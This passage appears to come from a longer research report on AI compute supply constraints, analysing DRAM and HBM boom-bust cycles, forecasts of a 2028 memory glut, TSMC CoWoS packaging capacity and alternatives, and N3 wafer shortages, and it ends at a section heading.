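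Some inference work can run on cheaper memory. A language model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once and uses each weight for many tokens (pieces of text), so arithmetic tends to be the limit. During decode, it writes one token at a time and needs very fast memory, because for each token the chip fetches the weights and the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the conversation so far.

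NVIDIA's proposed Rubin CPX, which uses GDDR7 instead of HBM, would suit prefill much better than decode. GDDR7 is still DRAM and uses some of the same scarce wafers, but it doesn't need HBM's vias or stacking. If its trade ratio is close to one, each gigabyte of HBM it replaces would free two to three gigabytes' worth of ordinary DRAM capacity. Operators can also move parts of the KV cache they don't need immediately to flash storage, which SK Hynix lists as one of the uses for its new NAND fab.

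The remaining source of additional HBM supply is memory that phone and PC makers no longer buy. Chiam and colleagues consider a 10 to 15 percent fall in consumer shipments more likely than a 25 percent fall. They calculate that a 10 percent fall would free about 11 billion gigabits, or 3 percent of DRAM demand. If each bit of HBM takes the capacity needed for three to four bits of ordinary DRAM, this would increase HBM supply by at most 8 to 11 percent.

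Manufacturers may already have allocated much of that memory to other uses. Chiam and colleagues believe that Samsung, and probably its competitors, planned for a 10 to 15 percent fall when allocating capacity. Servers also need more ordinary DRAM, both for AI systems and to replace ageing machines, and Chiam and colleagues expect that growth to more than offset weaker consumer demand over the next two years.

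## Whether the memory boom will end in a glut, as earlier ones did

The last two DRAM booms each ended with contract prices falling by about two-thirds. Several research firms and banks expect prices to fall again in 2028, when many new fabs will be running. For AI compute, the size of that fall would matter less than its cause, which could be makers producing enough memory or companies buying fewer accelerators.

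### How the memory cycle works

Ordinary DRAM from one maker can usually replace DRAM from another, and buyers can't do without it, so a small shortage raises prices a lot. Makers use the profits to build fabs. A new fab takes about two years or more to start producing, and prices stay high in the meantime, so makers keep approving more of them. The fabs then open at around the same time, and prices collapse. Makers keep producing anyway, because most of a fab's cost is in the building and machines, and they can't recover that money by stopping production. Eventually they cut investment, and a few years later too little new capacity arrives.

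Suppose supply is 6 units short of demand, and three makers each add 4 units to gain market share. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but together they add 12 units and create a surplus of 6.

Customers make the swings larger by stockpiling. A company that uses 100 memory chips a month and wants an extra month's stock within five months will order 120 a month. When the shortage eases and it runs that stock down at the same pace, it will order 80 a month, a third fewer, although it still uses 100.

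The table shows the last two cycles. The prices are TrendForce's monthly contract prices for a standard 8-gigabit PC chip, and the other figures come from SK Hynix's accounts and announcements.

| | 2017–2019 cycle | 2021–2023 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Peak price | $8.19 (September 2018) | $4.10 (third quarter of 2021) |
| Lowest price | $2.81 (late 2019) | $1.30 (September 2023) |
| Fall | 66% | 68% |
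| SK Hynix's operating result | From a profit of 20.8 trillion won in 2018 to 2.7 trillion in 2019 | From a profit of 12.4 trillion won in 2021 to a loss of 7.7 trillion in 2023 |
| SK Hynix's investment | Down about a quarter in 2019 | Plan to cut 2023 spending by more than half |

In late 2018, cloud companies paused purchases to use up their stock. In 2022, demand for PCs and phones dropped after the pandemic. Inventories peaked in early 2023, when Micron wrote down its inventory by $1.4 billion in a single quarter. Samsung resisted cutting production until that April, and prices still fell for another five months.

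Earlier busts drove some makers out of business. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in January 2009 and Japan's Elpida in February 2012, after which Micron bought Elpida. That left three large makers. Both crashes in the table happened after this consolidation, even though it had been reasonable to hope that the three would avoid overbuilding.

The investment cuts of 2023 probably contributed to the current shortage, since if SK Hynix had started a fab that year, it could have been producing by 2026. Few people saw the shortage coming even at the end of 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *Even Including HBM... Overall DRAM Prices May Drop Up to 5%* reports that TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to fall 8 to 13 percent in the first quarter of 2025.

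### HBM made to order

People who think this boom will end without a glut often point first to HBM. Accelerator designers test and approve each maker's HBM before buying it, so makers produce it largely to order and have less reason to build up unsold stock.

But approval doesn't tie a customer to one supplier. Samsung's share of the HBM market rose from 21 to 33 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, while SK Hynix's fell from 58 to 50 percent, according to Counterpoint figures cited in *强劲的2027、审慎的2028* (张, 2026). Once several makers have approval, they can compete on price.

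Makers can also move wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM, which yields three or four times as many gigabytes per wafer. HBM uses roughly a quarter of DRAM wafers, so a 15 percent cut in HBM orders would free almost 4 percent of all wafers and could raise ordinary DRAM output by 5 percent. Goldman Sachs expects DRAM supply to be 5.1 percent short of demand in 2027 (김, 2026, *반도체 호시절도 내년까지*). A modest fall in HBM orders could therefore end the shortage of ordinary DRAM too.

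### Contracts, prepayments and double ordering

Long-term agreements are the best evidence that this cycle is different. They cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Micron has signed 26, with prepayments and other financial commitments worth $32 billion. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, says customers must pay under these agreements even if they don't take the memory. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* argues that such agreements could moderate the usual price swings.

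How much these agreements help depends on their terms. Some of Micron's fix a price or a price range, but others have no pricing terms, so they guarantee volume but not revenue. Before the 2022 downturn, Micron said that annual volume agreements covered more than three-quarters of its revenue, yet it lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 fiscal year. The new agreements last longer and involve $32 billion up front, though that is less than two months of Micron's recent sales.

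Goldman Sachs estimates that customers would have a financial reason to break their agreements if ordinary DRAM prices fell 32 to 54 percent below the bank's forecast over the next two years, 张 reports. That forecast already has prices falling 19 percent in 2028, so that year's threshold would be 45 to 63 percent below the 2027 level. Prices fell further than this in the last two crashes, although those declines are measured between single months, while Goldman forecasts yearly averages. Most agreements would probably survive an ordinary downturn, but a repeat of 2019 or 2023 would severely strain them. Customers can also ask for better terms without defaulting, and a maker that wants their next order may agree.

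Contracts also push any change in demand onto the memory they don't cover. If they cover half of supply and total demand falls by 5 percent, demand for the other half falls by 10 percent. In late 2026, some Chinese cloud companies cut their planned purchases of server DRAM outside their long-term agreements, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). North American companies bought much of that DRAM instead, so memory makers lost few sales.

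The same effect can make a shortage look worse than it is. Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* that industry sources expected DRAM supply from leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over two or three quarters. Since SK Hynix's total shipments were still rising in the third quarter, this forecast probably refers to the supply left for buyers without contracts. These buyers have a strong reason to order more than they need, and some of that demand will disappear once they can get prompt delivery.

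Some customers have even offered to pay for SK Hynix's production lines. That would move the risk of a bust from the maker to the customer. It wouldn't make a bust less likely, because the lines would add the same capacity whoever paid for them, and a maker spending someone else's money has less reason to be cautious.

### Cleanrooms and the race to build

A shortage of cleanrooms limits how quickly memory makers can overbuild. This is a good reason to doubt that a glut will arrive in 2027, which Goldman thinks may be the tightest year for DRAM supply in fifteen years. But a glut could still come later. The delay between approving a fab and filling it makes the cycle's swings so severe, and most of the cleanrooms that makers approved during this shortage will open from 2027 onwards.

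Each maker also loses market share if it waits while its rivals build. Samsung has started work on its HBM plant at Onyang about a year earlier than planned and now aims to begin production in June 2028. Micron spent more than $25 billion on capacity in its 2026 fiscal year and plans to spend over $10 billion more on buildings alone in 2027.

If prices fell, makers could leave some of the new cleanrooms empty, but filling them may look profitable even after a steep fall. Micron's production costs are only about 13 cents per dollar of sales, so its prices could fall by more than 80 percent before the average product sold for less than it cost to make. Goldman calculates that even a price fall as bad as those in recent severe downturns would leave Samsung with an operating margin of 35 percent in 2028. If that is right, makers might keep expanding through a downturn that would once have forced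 them to stop.

China's CXMT is a fourth large competitor. Goldman assumes that its output, measured in bits, will grow 48 percent in 2026, 36 percent in 2027 and 32 percent in 2028, reaching about 2.7 times its 2025 level. The bank expects CXMT to start supplying older generations of HBM in 2027 and to have 6 percent of the HBM market in 2028.

### The case for a glut by 2028

By July 2026, investors were asking whether record spending on data centres could eventually push DRAM back into oversupply (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). Forecasters have since become more cautious about 2028. The forecasts below come from *Memory shortage to ease in 2027 before chip growth hits 2029 wall* (Chiang, 2026), *2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어* (황, 2026), *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (EconoTimes, 2026), 김, 张 and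 GeekRadar.

| Forecaster | Date (2026) | 2027 | 2028 and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmaintell | September | Shortage narrows significantly | Market grows in 2028, possible pullback in 2029 |
| Counterpoint | October | Prices stable | DRAM and NAND prices fall 20–30% |
| Morgan Stanley | November | New fabs start opening late in the year | More supply could reduce profits |
| Goldman Sachs | November | DRAM prices up 32%, supply 5.1% short | DRAM prices down 19%, supply 1.2% short |
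| TrendForce | November | Quarterly price rises shrink from 5–10% to 0–5% | Prices start falling in the first quarter |
| Micron | November | Tighter than 2026 | Tighter than 2026 |

Most of these forecasters expect lower prices in 2028, but none predicts a large surplus that year. Counterpoint's analyst describes the change as a return to normal, with memory going back to phones and cars. Goldman expects prices to fall while supply is still slightly short.

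But an error of a few percent in forecast demand could turn a gentle decline into a bust. In Goldman's forecast, the shortage shrinks by about 4 percentage points and prices fall by 19 percent, or roughly 5 percent per point. That ratio is a crude guide, but if it held, a surplus of 5 percent would push prices down about another 30 percent, close to the level at which some customers might break their contracts.

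Demand could easily fall short by that much. TrendForce found that buyers were already reviewing their plans for 2027 and 2028, according to 第一财经's *需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Their reasons included US policy on data centres and the chance that NVIDIA would change how it finances smaller cloud companies. In TrendForce's pessimistic scenario, buyers also run down their stocks, and prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027.

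The cloud companies may also be running out of money. Counterpoint calculates that the largest now put more than 80 percent of their operating cash flow into capital spending, up from less than 50 percent in the past. It thinks growth in that spending could approach zero in 2028.

Expensive memory makes this worse. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that cloud companies' capital spending would rise 98 percent in 2026 and 50 percent in 2027, and that memory's share of it would grow from 47 percent in 2026 to 68 percent in 2027. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would have $105 for everything except memory in 2026 and $95 in 2027. TrendForce has since cut its forecast of 2027 DRAM revenue to $1.15 trillion, according to 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026), so memory's share may rise less than it first forecast. But if memory keeps taking up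 more of the budget, companies will eventually buy fewer accelerators.

TrendForce expects NAND flash, which the same companies make for storage, to return to oversupply in 2027. This may be an early sign of where the rest of the memory market is heading. When Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for flash drives, North American buyers did not make up the difference, although they largely had for DRAM.

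### SK Hynix's shares and Korea's exports

SK Hynix's shares peaked in June 2026. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *SK Hynix $720bn bet meets a halved share price* that by mid-August they had lost about half their value and Samsung's had lost 34 percent, although both companies had reported record earnings in between. Investors had expected more than SK Hynix's record second-quarter profit, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix shatters Q2 earnings record amid AI peak concerns*. SK Hynix's shares jumped 10.9 percent after the third-quarter results, then fell again. On 23 November they closed at 1,085,000 won, their lowest since April.

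Memory shares often fall before memory prices do, because investors react when price increases slow down. In TrendForce's forecasts, the increases slowed quickly, from about 60 percent for ordinary DRAM in the second quarter to between 13 and 18 percent for server DRAM in the third.

Goldman estimates that investors have already priced SK Hynix and Samsung shares for zero growth in cloud companies' capital spending in 2028 and for memory prices 40 percent below the bank's earlier forecast. In November Goldman cut its target price for SK Hynix from 3.5 million to 2 million won but still recommended buying the shares, and Morgan Stanley cut its target to 1.6 million. Investors are therefore gloomier than either bank. They could be right, but the shares also fell because expectations were so high in June.

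South Korea's central bank has become more worried too. In July it dismissed fears that the chip cycle had peaked, pointing out that supply was growing slowly (The Korea Times' *BOK sees AI-driven chip supercycle continuing, dismisses 'peak-out' concerns* (2026)). By October it had modelled what would happen if US technology companies slowed their spending. In that scenario, Korean chip exports in 2027 would be $50 to $100 billion lower than forecast and economic growth 0.4 percentage points lower, as 冯 (2026) reports in *AI“金丝雀”拉响警报*.

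This scenario was mild because it assumed chip prices would fall by only 10 percent. Korea exported $56.4 billion of chips in October, almost half of its exports, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026). At that rate, a 10 percent price drop would reduce export revenue by about $68 billion a year, which is within the bank's range. A crash like the last two would reduce it by several times as much.

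### Four scenarios for AI demand

Satoshi Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at Japan's RIKEN institute, published a study of the AI industry's finances in July 2026. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, measures demand by the memory bandwidth that AI models need to generate text. It grows when people use more tokens and shrinks when each token requires less data from memory:

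bandwidth demand next year = bandwidth demand this year × token growth × (1 − efficiency gain)

Matsuoka's standard assumption is an efficiency gain of 30 percent a year, at which token use has to grow about 1.43-fold a year to keep bandwidth demand constant. Matsuoka compares four cases against the capacity companies have announced, which grows about 2.6-fold from 2026 to 2029.

| Case | Token growth per year | Efficiency gain per year | Result |
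|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 6-fold, slowing to 2-fold by 2030 | 30% | Demand reaches 20 times capacity by 2031 |
| Base | 2.2-fold throughout | 30% | Capacity nearly full through 2027, then too small |
| Downside | 3-fold, slowing to 1.1-fold by 2030 | 35% | Demand peaks around 2028, and less than 60% of capacity is in use in 2030 |
| Worst | 2.5-fold, slowing to 1.2-fold or less | Rising to 40% | Demand peaks in 2027, with a crash in 2028 |

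In the worst case, new memory fabs open just as demand is falling, as happened in earlier busts. Matsuoka assigns a 25 percent probability to a broader crash scenario that includes both the downside and worst cases, but this is a personal judgement that changed several times during drafting.

Matsuoka holds capacity fixed at announced levels to show the pressure in each case. This is a fair approximation for a year or two because fabs take so long to build, but it is unrealistic by 2031. Companies would build far more if demand were 20 times capacity, and would cancel projects if 40 percent of their machines were idle.

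More seriously, the study treats efficiency and token use as independent. Its worst case combines fast efficiency gains with slow growth in demand, but people usually use more tokens when they become cheaper to produce, so the gains should partly offset the slow growth. The bandwidth measure also suits text generation much better than training, even though Matsuoka expects the compute for the largest training runs to grow 2.5-fold a year.

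The pessimistic cases depend on the claim that businesses switched from using as many tokens as possible to economising on them in the second quarter of 2026. Matsuoka acknowledges that the evidence covered only a few weeks and that one large platform's token volumes were still accelerating in late June. GPU rents were still high in October, so a slump had probably not begun by then.

The study can't settle when memory prices will fall, because it assumes the timing. In its main set of hardware prices, HBM prices return to normal from 2028, and in an alternative set they stay high until 2030.

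### Two ways for memory to become plentiful

Memory prices would fall if supply caught up or if demand for accelerators dropped, but the two would affect AI compute very differently. In the earlier invented example, doubling HBM supply raises the number of accelerators in service from 8 million to 8.5 million, the most that powered sites can hold. If customers instead want only 7 million, the number in service falls to that level, and no input is binding because all are in surplus.

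| Sign | Supply catches up | Demand for accelerators falls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM prices | Fall | Fall |
| HBM shipments | Keep growing | Level off or fall |
| Processor wafers and packaging | Stay tight or become tighter | Become easier to get |
| GPU rents | Stay high while another input is scarce | Fall as GPUs sit idle |

Goldman's forecast is closer to the first ending. It expects the HBM market to grow from $60 billion in 2026 to $200 billion in 2027 and $237 billion in 2028, even as ordinary DRAM gets cheaper. Cheaper memory would also help buyers who have reached their budget limits. If memory really took 68 percent of cloud companies' capital spending, a 19 percent fall in memory prices would free about 13 percent of that spending for more accelerators, sites or networking.

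The second ending could happen without any fall in AI use. Memory makers sell mostly to companies that are adding accelerators, so their sales depend on how much capacity those companies add each year. Matsuoka assumes that announced capacity will grow 45 percent in 2027, then 40, 30 and 15 percent in the following years. If capacity is 100 units in 2026, companies would add 45 units in 2027, then 58, 61 and 40. Additions would fall by about a third in 2030 even though total capacity was still growing. Replacing old machines would soften the drop, but memory makers that had expanded to supply 61 units a year could still have far too much production capacity.

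In a glut, memory makers would cut investment, as they did in 2019 and 2023. Because new fabs take so long to build, a slump in 2028 could leave too little memory to meet a recovery in demand in 2030 or 2031, and memory could become the binding constraint again.

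## How far advanced packaging can expand

HBM must be joined to processor dies before an AI company can use it, and most of that work happens on TSMC's CoWoS lines. TSMC should end 2026 with about nine times the CoWoS capacity it had at the end of 2023, yet supply was still short in September. TSMC and its competitors plan to add much more capacity, but accelerator packages are also getting larger, so each packaging wafer holds fewer of them.

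### Why packaging grew faster than wafers or memory

Packaging lines are cheaper and quicker to add than fabs, partly because they need no EUV machines. Equipment vendors cited by TrendForce say these machines cost more than $150 million each. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive.

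TSMC can also put packaging lines in buildings that other industries no longer need. In 2024, it bought a display factory in Tainan from the panel maker Innolux and converted it for packaging. Converting the building into a leading-edge fab would have been harder.

TSMC also has a good reason to add packaging lines that are not very profitable in themselves, because AI customers that can't get their dies packaged have little use for more wafers. Advanced packaging brought in slightly more than 10 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, and most of the rest came from wafers.

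The table extends the outside estimates of CoWoS capacity that Epoch AI uses for 2024 and 2025. The later figures come from equipment makers, as reported in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026).

| End of year | TSMC's CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | About 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | About 1.9-fold |
| 2026 | About 130,000 | About 1.9-fold |
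| 2027 (planned) | At least 200,000, possibly 240,000–260,000 | 1.5-fold to 2-fold |

The upper figure for 2027 may be too optimistic, since AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 260,000 as TSMC's plan for 2028. One public statement by TSMC helps check the estimates. In May 2026 the company forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold in five years. If capacity reaches 200,000 wafers in 2027, that growth implies at most 10,600 in 2022, which fits reasonably well with the 13,000 to 16,000 estimated for the end of 2023.

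TSMC originally planned only 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. In June 2025, the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES forecast 88,000 and thought a shortage in 2026 was fairly unlikely because US export restrictions would reduce Chinese demand. Capacity was almost 50 percent higher than DIGITIMES forecast, but there was still a shortage.

### Where the 20 percent gap comes from

According to one often-repeated estimate, the gap between CoWoS supply and demand shrinks from about 20 percent to 10 percent during 2026. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* attributes the estimate to TrendForce's tracking and concludes that packaging is no longer the bottleneck.

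The estimate comes from unnamed institutional investors, not TrendForce. Taiwan's Economic Daily News quoted them, and TrendForce's news service, which works separately from its research team, relayed the report in *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026). The investors put the supply-demand gap at 20 percent in June and forecast 10 percent for December.

TrendForce was more cautious in its April report, *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026). It expected the severe shortage to start easing only slightly by 2027, helped by growth of more than 60 percent in TSMC's capacity. A month after the investors' estimate appeared, TSMC's C.C. Wei said that packaging was limiting his customers' growth.

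The investors' forecast also requires demand to grow slowly. Suppose the gap is a share of demand and TSMC could supply 100,000 wafers a month in mid-2026, halfway between the two year-end figures. With a 20 percent gap, demand would have been 125,000. With 130,000 wafers in December and a 10 percent gap, demand would be 144,000, an increase of only 16 percent in half a year while supply rose 30 percent.

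Morgan Stanley expects much faster growth in 2027. According to 华尔街见闻's *谁在抢CoWoS？*, it forecasts that major customers will demand 1.384 million CoWoS wafers in 2026 and 2.682 million in 2027. TrendForce's news service cites investors who expect TSMC's capacity to be about 1.3 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. It calls these "units", but they match the monthly wafer figures.

| Year | Demand (million wafers) | TSMC's capacity (million wafers) | Shortfall |
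|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.38 | 1.3 | 6% |
| 2027 | 2.68 | 2.0 | 25% |

On these figures, TSMC alone would fall further behind in 2027. Other packaging companies could make up the difference. The investors estimate their new capacity at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 to 720,000 a year, which is almost exactly the shortfall. But Morgan Stanley's demand figure may be too high if it includes inflated orders.

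### More lines at TSMC and its partners

TSMC is building 13 fabs for leading-edge wafers and packaging in Taiwan, and it plans packaging plants in Arizona. Crews at its new sites work around the clock. Tool deliveries are the main risk to the 2027 target. As of July, TSMC had not yet divided its orders among equipment makers, some of which worried that they would deliver late.

Most of the new lines will probably be for CoWoS-L, which uses small silicon bridges. The older CoWoS-S has a single sheet of silicon under all the dies and can join two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, according to 蘇 (2026), in *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？*. Larger packages run into physical limits in making the silicon sheet. NVIDIA and AMD already use CoWoS-L, and TrendForce expects Amazon and Microsoft to adopt it in 2027.

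Accelerators also compete with other chips for these lines. NVIDIA packages its Vera CPUs with CoWoS-R, a version whose interposer has no silicon, and its switch chips with CoWoS-S. Morgan Stanley expects the CPUs alone to need more than 100,000 wafers.

TSMC's customers can also use outside packaging companies, mainly ASE and its subsidiary SPIL in Taiwan, and Amkor in the United States. These companies can do the whole CoWoS process or only the last stage, mounting the finished pieces on substrates. Chiam and colleagues report that NVIDIA has already used Amkor to package H200s meant for China. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) attributes much of ASE's growth to TSMC's lack of CoWoS capacity.

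ASE and SPIL also have their own designs. ASE's FOCoS connects the dies through up to twelve thin layers of wiring, and SPIL's FOEB embeds silicon bridges in such layers, much as CoWoS-L does. The main obstacle is package size. According to 张, Wei told analysts in October that TSMC was already producing packages five times the largest area a lithography tool can print in one exposure, and that he believed no other company could. He was talking about competitors, but large packages are also risky for an inexperienced partner.

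It is also unclear how much of the partners' capacity can handle large accelerators. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts shipments of 26 million high-end accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 percent of them. TSMC would therefore package 22.3 million accelerators from about 2 million wafers, or 11 per wafer. That leaves only 3.7 million for everyone else, although the partners' new lines could package 7 to 8 million at the same rate. Those lines may start late, work on smaller chips or mostly finish packages that TSMC began. In any of these cases, they would close less of the 2027 shortfall than their wafer numbers suggest.

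### Intel's EMIB

Intel's EMIB replaces the full-size interposer with small silicon bridges embedded in the substrate under the edges of neighbouring dies, so the dense wiring exists only where two dies meet. This should cost less than CoWoS if yields are similar. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, which shortens the signal path.

Google will probably adopt EMIB-T for its accelerators in 2027, and Amazon is testing EMIB, according to TrendForce research reported by 蘇. Chiam and colleagues had written in March that both companies were adopting it to different degrees. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said on the second-quarter earnings call that Intel was preparing EMIB-T for high-volume production in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026).

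The main technical obstacle for EMIB is that its substrate has coarser wiring than an interposer, which limits how much data the package can carry. In *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025), TrendForce expected designers of custom accelerators to move toward EMIB, while GPU makers stayed with CoWoS for its higher bandwidth and shorter signal delays. EMIB could still help NVIDIA if Google and Amazon switch to it and free up capacity at TSMC. TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the main packaging method for AI chips until 2028 because it is more mature and has better yields.

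### Panels instead of wafers

TSMC's own longer-term answer is CoPoS (chip-on-panel-on-substrate), which replaces the round wafer with a square panel 310 millimetres on each side. The panel has 36 percent more area than a 300-millimetre wafer, and large rectangles fit into a square better than into a circle.

CoPoS will arrive too late to help in 2027. TSMC set up a development line at its subsidiary VisEra in 2025 and plans pilot production for mid-2027. TrendForce's *TSMC Accelerates CoPoS Development* (2026) puts mass production in the second half of 2028. TrendForce expects NVIDIA's Feynman, a later GPU platform, to be the first product to use CoPoS, with full production in 2028 or 2029.

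Warping is the main difficulty. A panel consists of several materials that expand by different amounts when heated, so it bends during processing. This makes it harder for lithography tools to align each layer with the one below, and yields fall. Suppliers have developed insulating materials that harden below 180°C to reduce the stress. Taiwan's display makers already package simple power and radio chips on panels as large as 620 by 750 millimetres, using old production lines they have fully paid for. That experience is useful, but AI accelerators need far denser wiring than those chips do.

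### Larger packages, fewer per wafer

A lithography tool can print at most 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, in one exposure. TSMC makes larger interposers by joining several exposures or, in CoWoS-L, by using several bridges. Its packages are now about five times the single-exposure limit, and it is developing packages of nine and fourteen times that limit. It expects to exceed fourteen times by 2029.

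The number of accelerators a packaging line produces depends on how many interposers fit on each wafer:

accelerators per month = wafers per month × interposers per wafer × packaging yield

A wafer 300 millimetres across has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. The table's figures are based on square interposers in straight rows that can each shift sideways, with no allowance for saw cuts or the unusable rim.

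| Interposer size | Side of the square | Number per wafer | Wafer area used | Number per CoPoS panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 exposures | 65 mm | 12 | 73% | 16 |
| 9 exposures | 88 mm | 6 | 66% | 9 |
| 14 exposures | 110 mm | 3 | 51% | 4 |

The first row is close to the 11 accelerators per wafer implied by the forecasts for 2027. Going from five exposures to nine makes the interposer 80 percent larger but halves the number that fit on a wafer, because more of the area near the round edge is wasted. Six per wafer is optimistic, since leaving a rim of one or two millimetres unused would reduce it to five.

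If every package were the smallest size in the table, TSMC's 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 would carry 1.56 million accelerators. If every package had nine exposures, TSMC would need twice as many wafers, 260,000 a month, to carry the same number. With fourteen exposures, those 260,000 wafers would carry 780,000.

A larger package normally holds more processor dies and memory, so compute grows faster than the number of accelerators. If the contents grow in proportion to the interposer's area, doubling the number of wafers while moving to nine-exposure interposers still increases the packaged silicon by 80 percent. With fourteen-exposure interposers, the increase is 40 percent. Larger packages therefore reduce the packaged silicon only through wasted wafer area and any fall in yield.

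Designers can reduce this loss by choosing a better shape for the interposer. A wafer still holds only three fourteen-exposure interposers measuring 102 by 118 millimetres, but a CoPoS panel holds six. Designers can also keep packages small, as NVIDIA reportedly did by switching from four processor dies to two in Rubin Ultra, but the two smaller packages that replace a large one must then communicate over slower links.

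### What could make packaging bind again

Packaging may already be the limit for some of TSMC's customers. TSMC has reportedly considered raising CoWoS prices by 20 percent (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). Packaging would hold back the whole industry again only if demand outgrew the planned lines or the lines produced less than expected.

Low yields are not the problem at present. TSMC says that its packages of 5.5 exposures consistently have yields above 98 percent, so perfect yields would add only about 2 percent to output. If defects were spread evenly over the interposer, the same defect rate would give yields of about 97 percent with nine exposures and 95 percent with fourteen:

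yield with n exposures = 0.98^(n ÷ 5.5)

This loss would be tolerable. A serious fall would have to come from a problem that worsens faster than the area grows, such as warping. TSMC might then have to delay its larger packages or make them at a low yield, and each failed package would waste more memory and processor dies than today.

Substrate shortages are harder for TSMC to fix because other companies make the substrates. The core of a substrate is glass cloth soaked in resin. Large packages need a grade of cloth called T-glass, which helps keep the substrate flat because it expands very little when heated. Most T-glass comes from one Japanese company, Nittobo. In April, TrendForce reported that NVIDIA had secured large volumes of T-glass and substrates early, while other companies, including Google, had been slower and couldn't get enough materials to meet their growth plans.

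Larger packages use up these materials faster. If the substrate grows in proportion to the interposer, a nine-exposure package needs 80 percent more substrate and glass cloth than a five-exposure one. Outsourcing to ASE or Amkor doesn't reduce this demand, because they need substrates too. CoPoS changes the interposer stage but still needs a substrate. EMIB might make the shortage worse, because it puts the bridges inside the substrate and needs finer wiring there. New substrate plants take about two years to build, so a shortage that starts in 2027 could last until 2029.

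Full packaging lines and high prices would not show which of these problems was responsible. More specific evidence would be:

| Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Too few packaging lines | Processor dies and HBM pile up while CoWoS lines run at full capacity |
| Larger packages | CoWoS wafer output rises quickly, but accelerator shipments don't |
| Low yields | TSMC reports yields well below 98 percent on nine-exposure packages, or customers delay products that use them |
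| Too few substrates or too little glass cloth | Interposers with dies already attached wait for substrates, and later packaging steps run below capacity |

Outsiders will have to rely mostly on shipment figures. If TSMC packages far fewer than 22 million accelerators from 2 million wafers in 2027, larger packages would be an obvious explanation. The total HBM in those accelerators would help test it. If that total also falls short while memory makers have unsold HBM, larger packages don't fully explain the shortfall, and low yields or missing substrates become more likely.

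## Leading-edge wafers and the machines that make them

Packaging lines are useful only if TSMC has processor dies to put through them. In 2024 and 2025 it had plenty, because AI chips used only about 11 percent of leading-edge wafers. By early 2026 it could no longer meet demand for N3, its 3-nanometre class, because AI companies were buying more chips and had moved to N3 at about the same time as each other.

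N3 began earning revenue in 2023, mostly from phone and PC chips designed by Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel. Google's TPU v7 was in production on N3 during 2025, and NVIDIA's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 followed in 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues. AMD and Meta also use N3. NVIDIA's previous generation, Blackwell, uses the older 5-nanometre class, so every Rubin sold in place of a Blackwell shifts demand from that class to N3. NVIDIA also chose N3 for the Vera CPU and its newest switch chips.

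Chiam and colleagues estimate that all these AI chips together will use just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These figures come from SemiAnalysis's own models. Part of the rise comes from phone makers moving to N2, which some had planned to do anyway.

The shortage affects some AI companies more than others. In *Dylan Patel*, a March 2026 podcast interview, the founder of SemiAnalysis said that NVIDIA had committed to large orders well before its rivals. When Google asked for more wafers in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent more for 2026. Patel says he inferred this account from supply-chain data. If he is right, wafers limited Google's TPU output while NVIDIA was more worried about memory.

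### Why TSMC had no room for more N3 lines

According to 张, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in October 2026 that the company doesn't normally add capacity to a node after it reaches its planned size. New buildings usually go to the next node, so when demand for N3 jumped, TSMC had few empty cleanrooms for more tools. To open a cleanroom in 2026, TSMC would have had to decide to build it in 2023 or 2024, and in mid-2023 AI processors brought in only about 6 percent of its revenue.

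Until new buildings open, TSMC can make slightly more N3 wafers in its existing ones. Chiam and colleagues report that it is running its N3 lines above their rated capacity and moving some steps of the N3 process to other fabs. They expect supply to fall short of demand until early 2028 despite these measures. Until then, an AI company that wants many more N3 wafers has to get ones that would otherwise go to another customer.

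### How many wafers phone and PC makers can give up

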